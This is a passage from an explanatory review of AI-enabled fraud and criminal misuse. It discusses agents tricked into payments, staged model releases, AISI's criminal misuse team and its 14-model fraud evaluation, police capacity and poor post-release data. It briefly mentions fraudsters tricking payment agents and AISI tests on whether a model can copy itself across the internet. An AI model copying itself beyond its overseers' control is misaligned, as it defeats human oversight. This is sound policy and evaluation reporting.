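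People are also starting to let AI agents pay for things, which gives fraudsters a new target. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* discusses who should bear the loss when someone tricks the agent, and says that regulation hasn't caught up.

Societies can be slow to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and they recommend releasing the most advanced models in stages to give societies more time. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on their work with a method for measuring how well a society could cope. Neither approach does much to protect people whose own government is using the model to watch them.

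### Who works on criminal misuse?

In February 2025, the UK government announced a criminal misuse team at AISI that would work with the Home Office. That July, AISI was recruiting a leader, a research scientist and a research engineer for the team, according to *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, which gives no budget or headcount. The team maps how criminals might use AI, looks for misuse in anonymised usage data and has experts play criminals. It also plans to test consumer apps, such as image editors.

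The fraud evaluation with 14 models followed in February 2026. It covered only text, although much reported AI fraud involves fake images and video. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* roughly shows how far this work lagged behind other areas. AISI had built more than 80 automated hacking tests and 50 tasks on whether a model can copy itself across the internet. Until then, its tests of criminal misuse had been single text questions that checked only whether the model would answer. In the agenda, AISI promises trials that compare models with people using internet search.

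Police capacity is another gap. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes a report, written with the Alan Turing Institute, that calls for an AI Crime Taskforce within Britain's National Crime Agency.

Data collected after models are released is still poor. RUSI quotes a 370% rise in British fraud reports that identify AI as an enabler, but such counts depend on victims noticing the AI. AISI wants to study criminal prompts with developers and the police. AI companies could start by publishing, for each group of accounts they ban for fraud, how long it was active, how many people it contacted and how much money it took, if they know.
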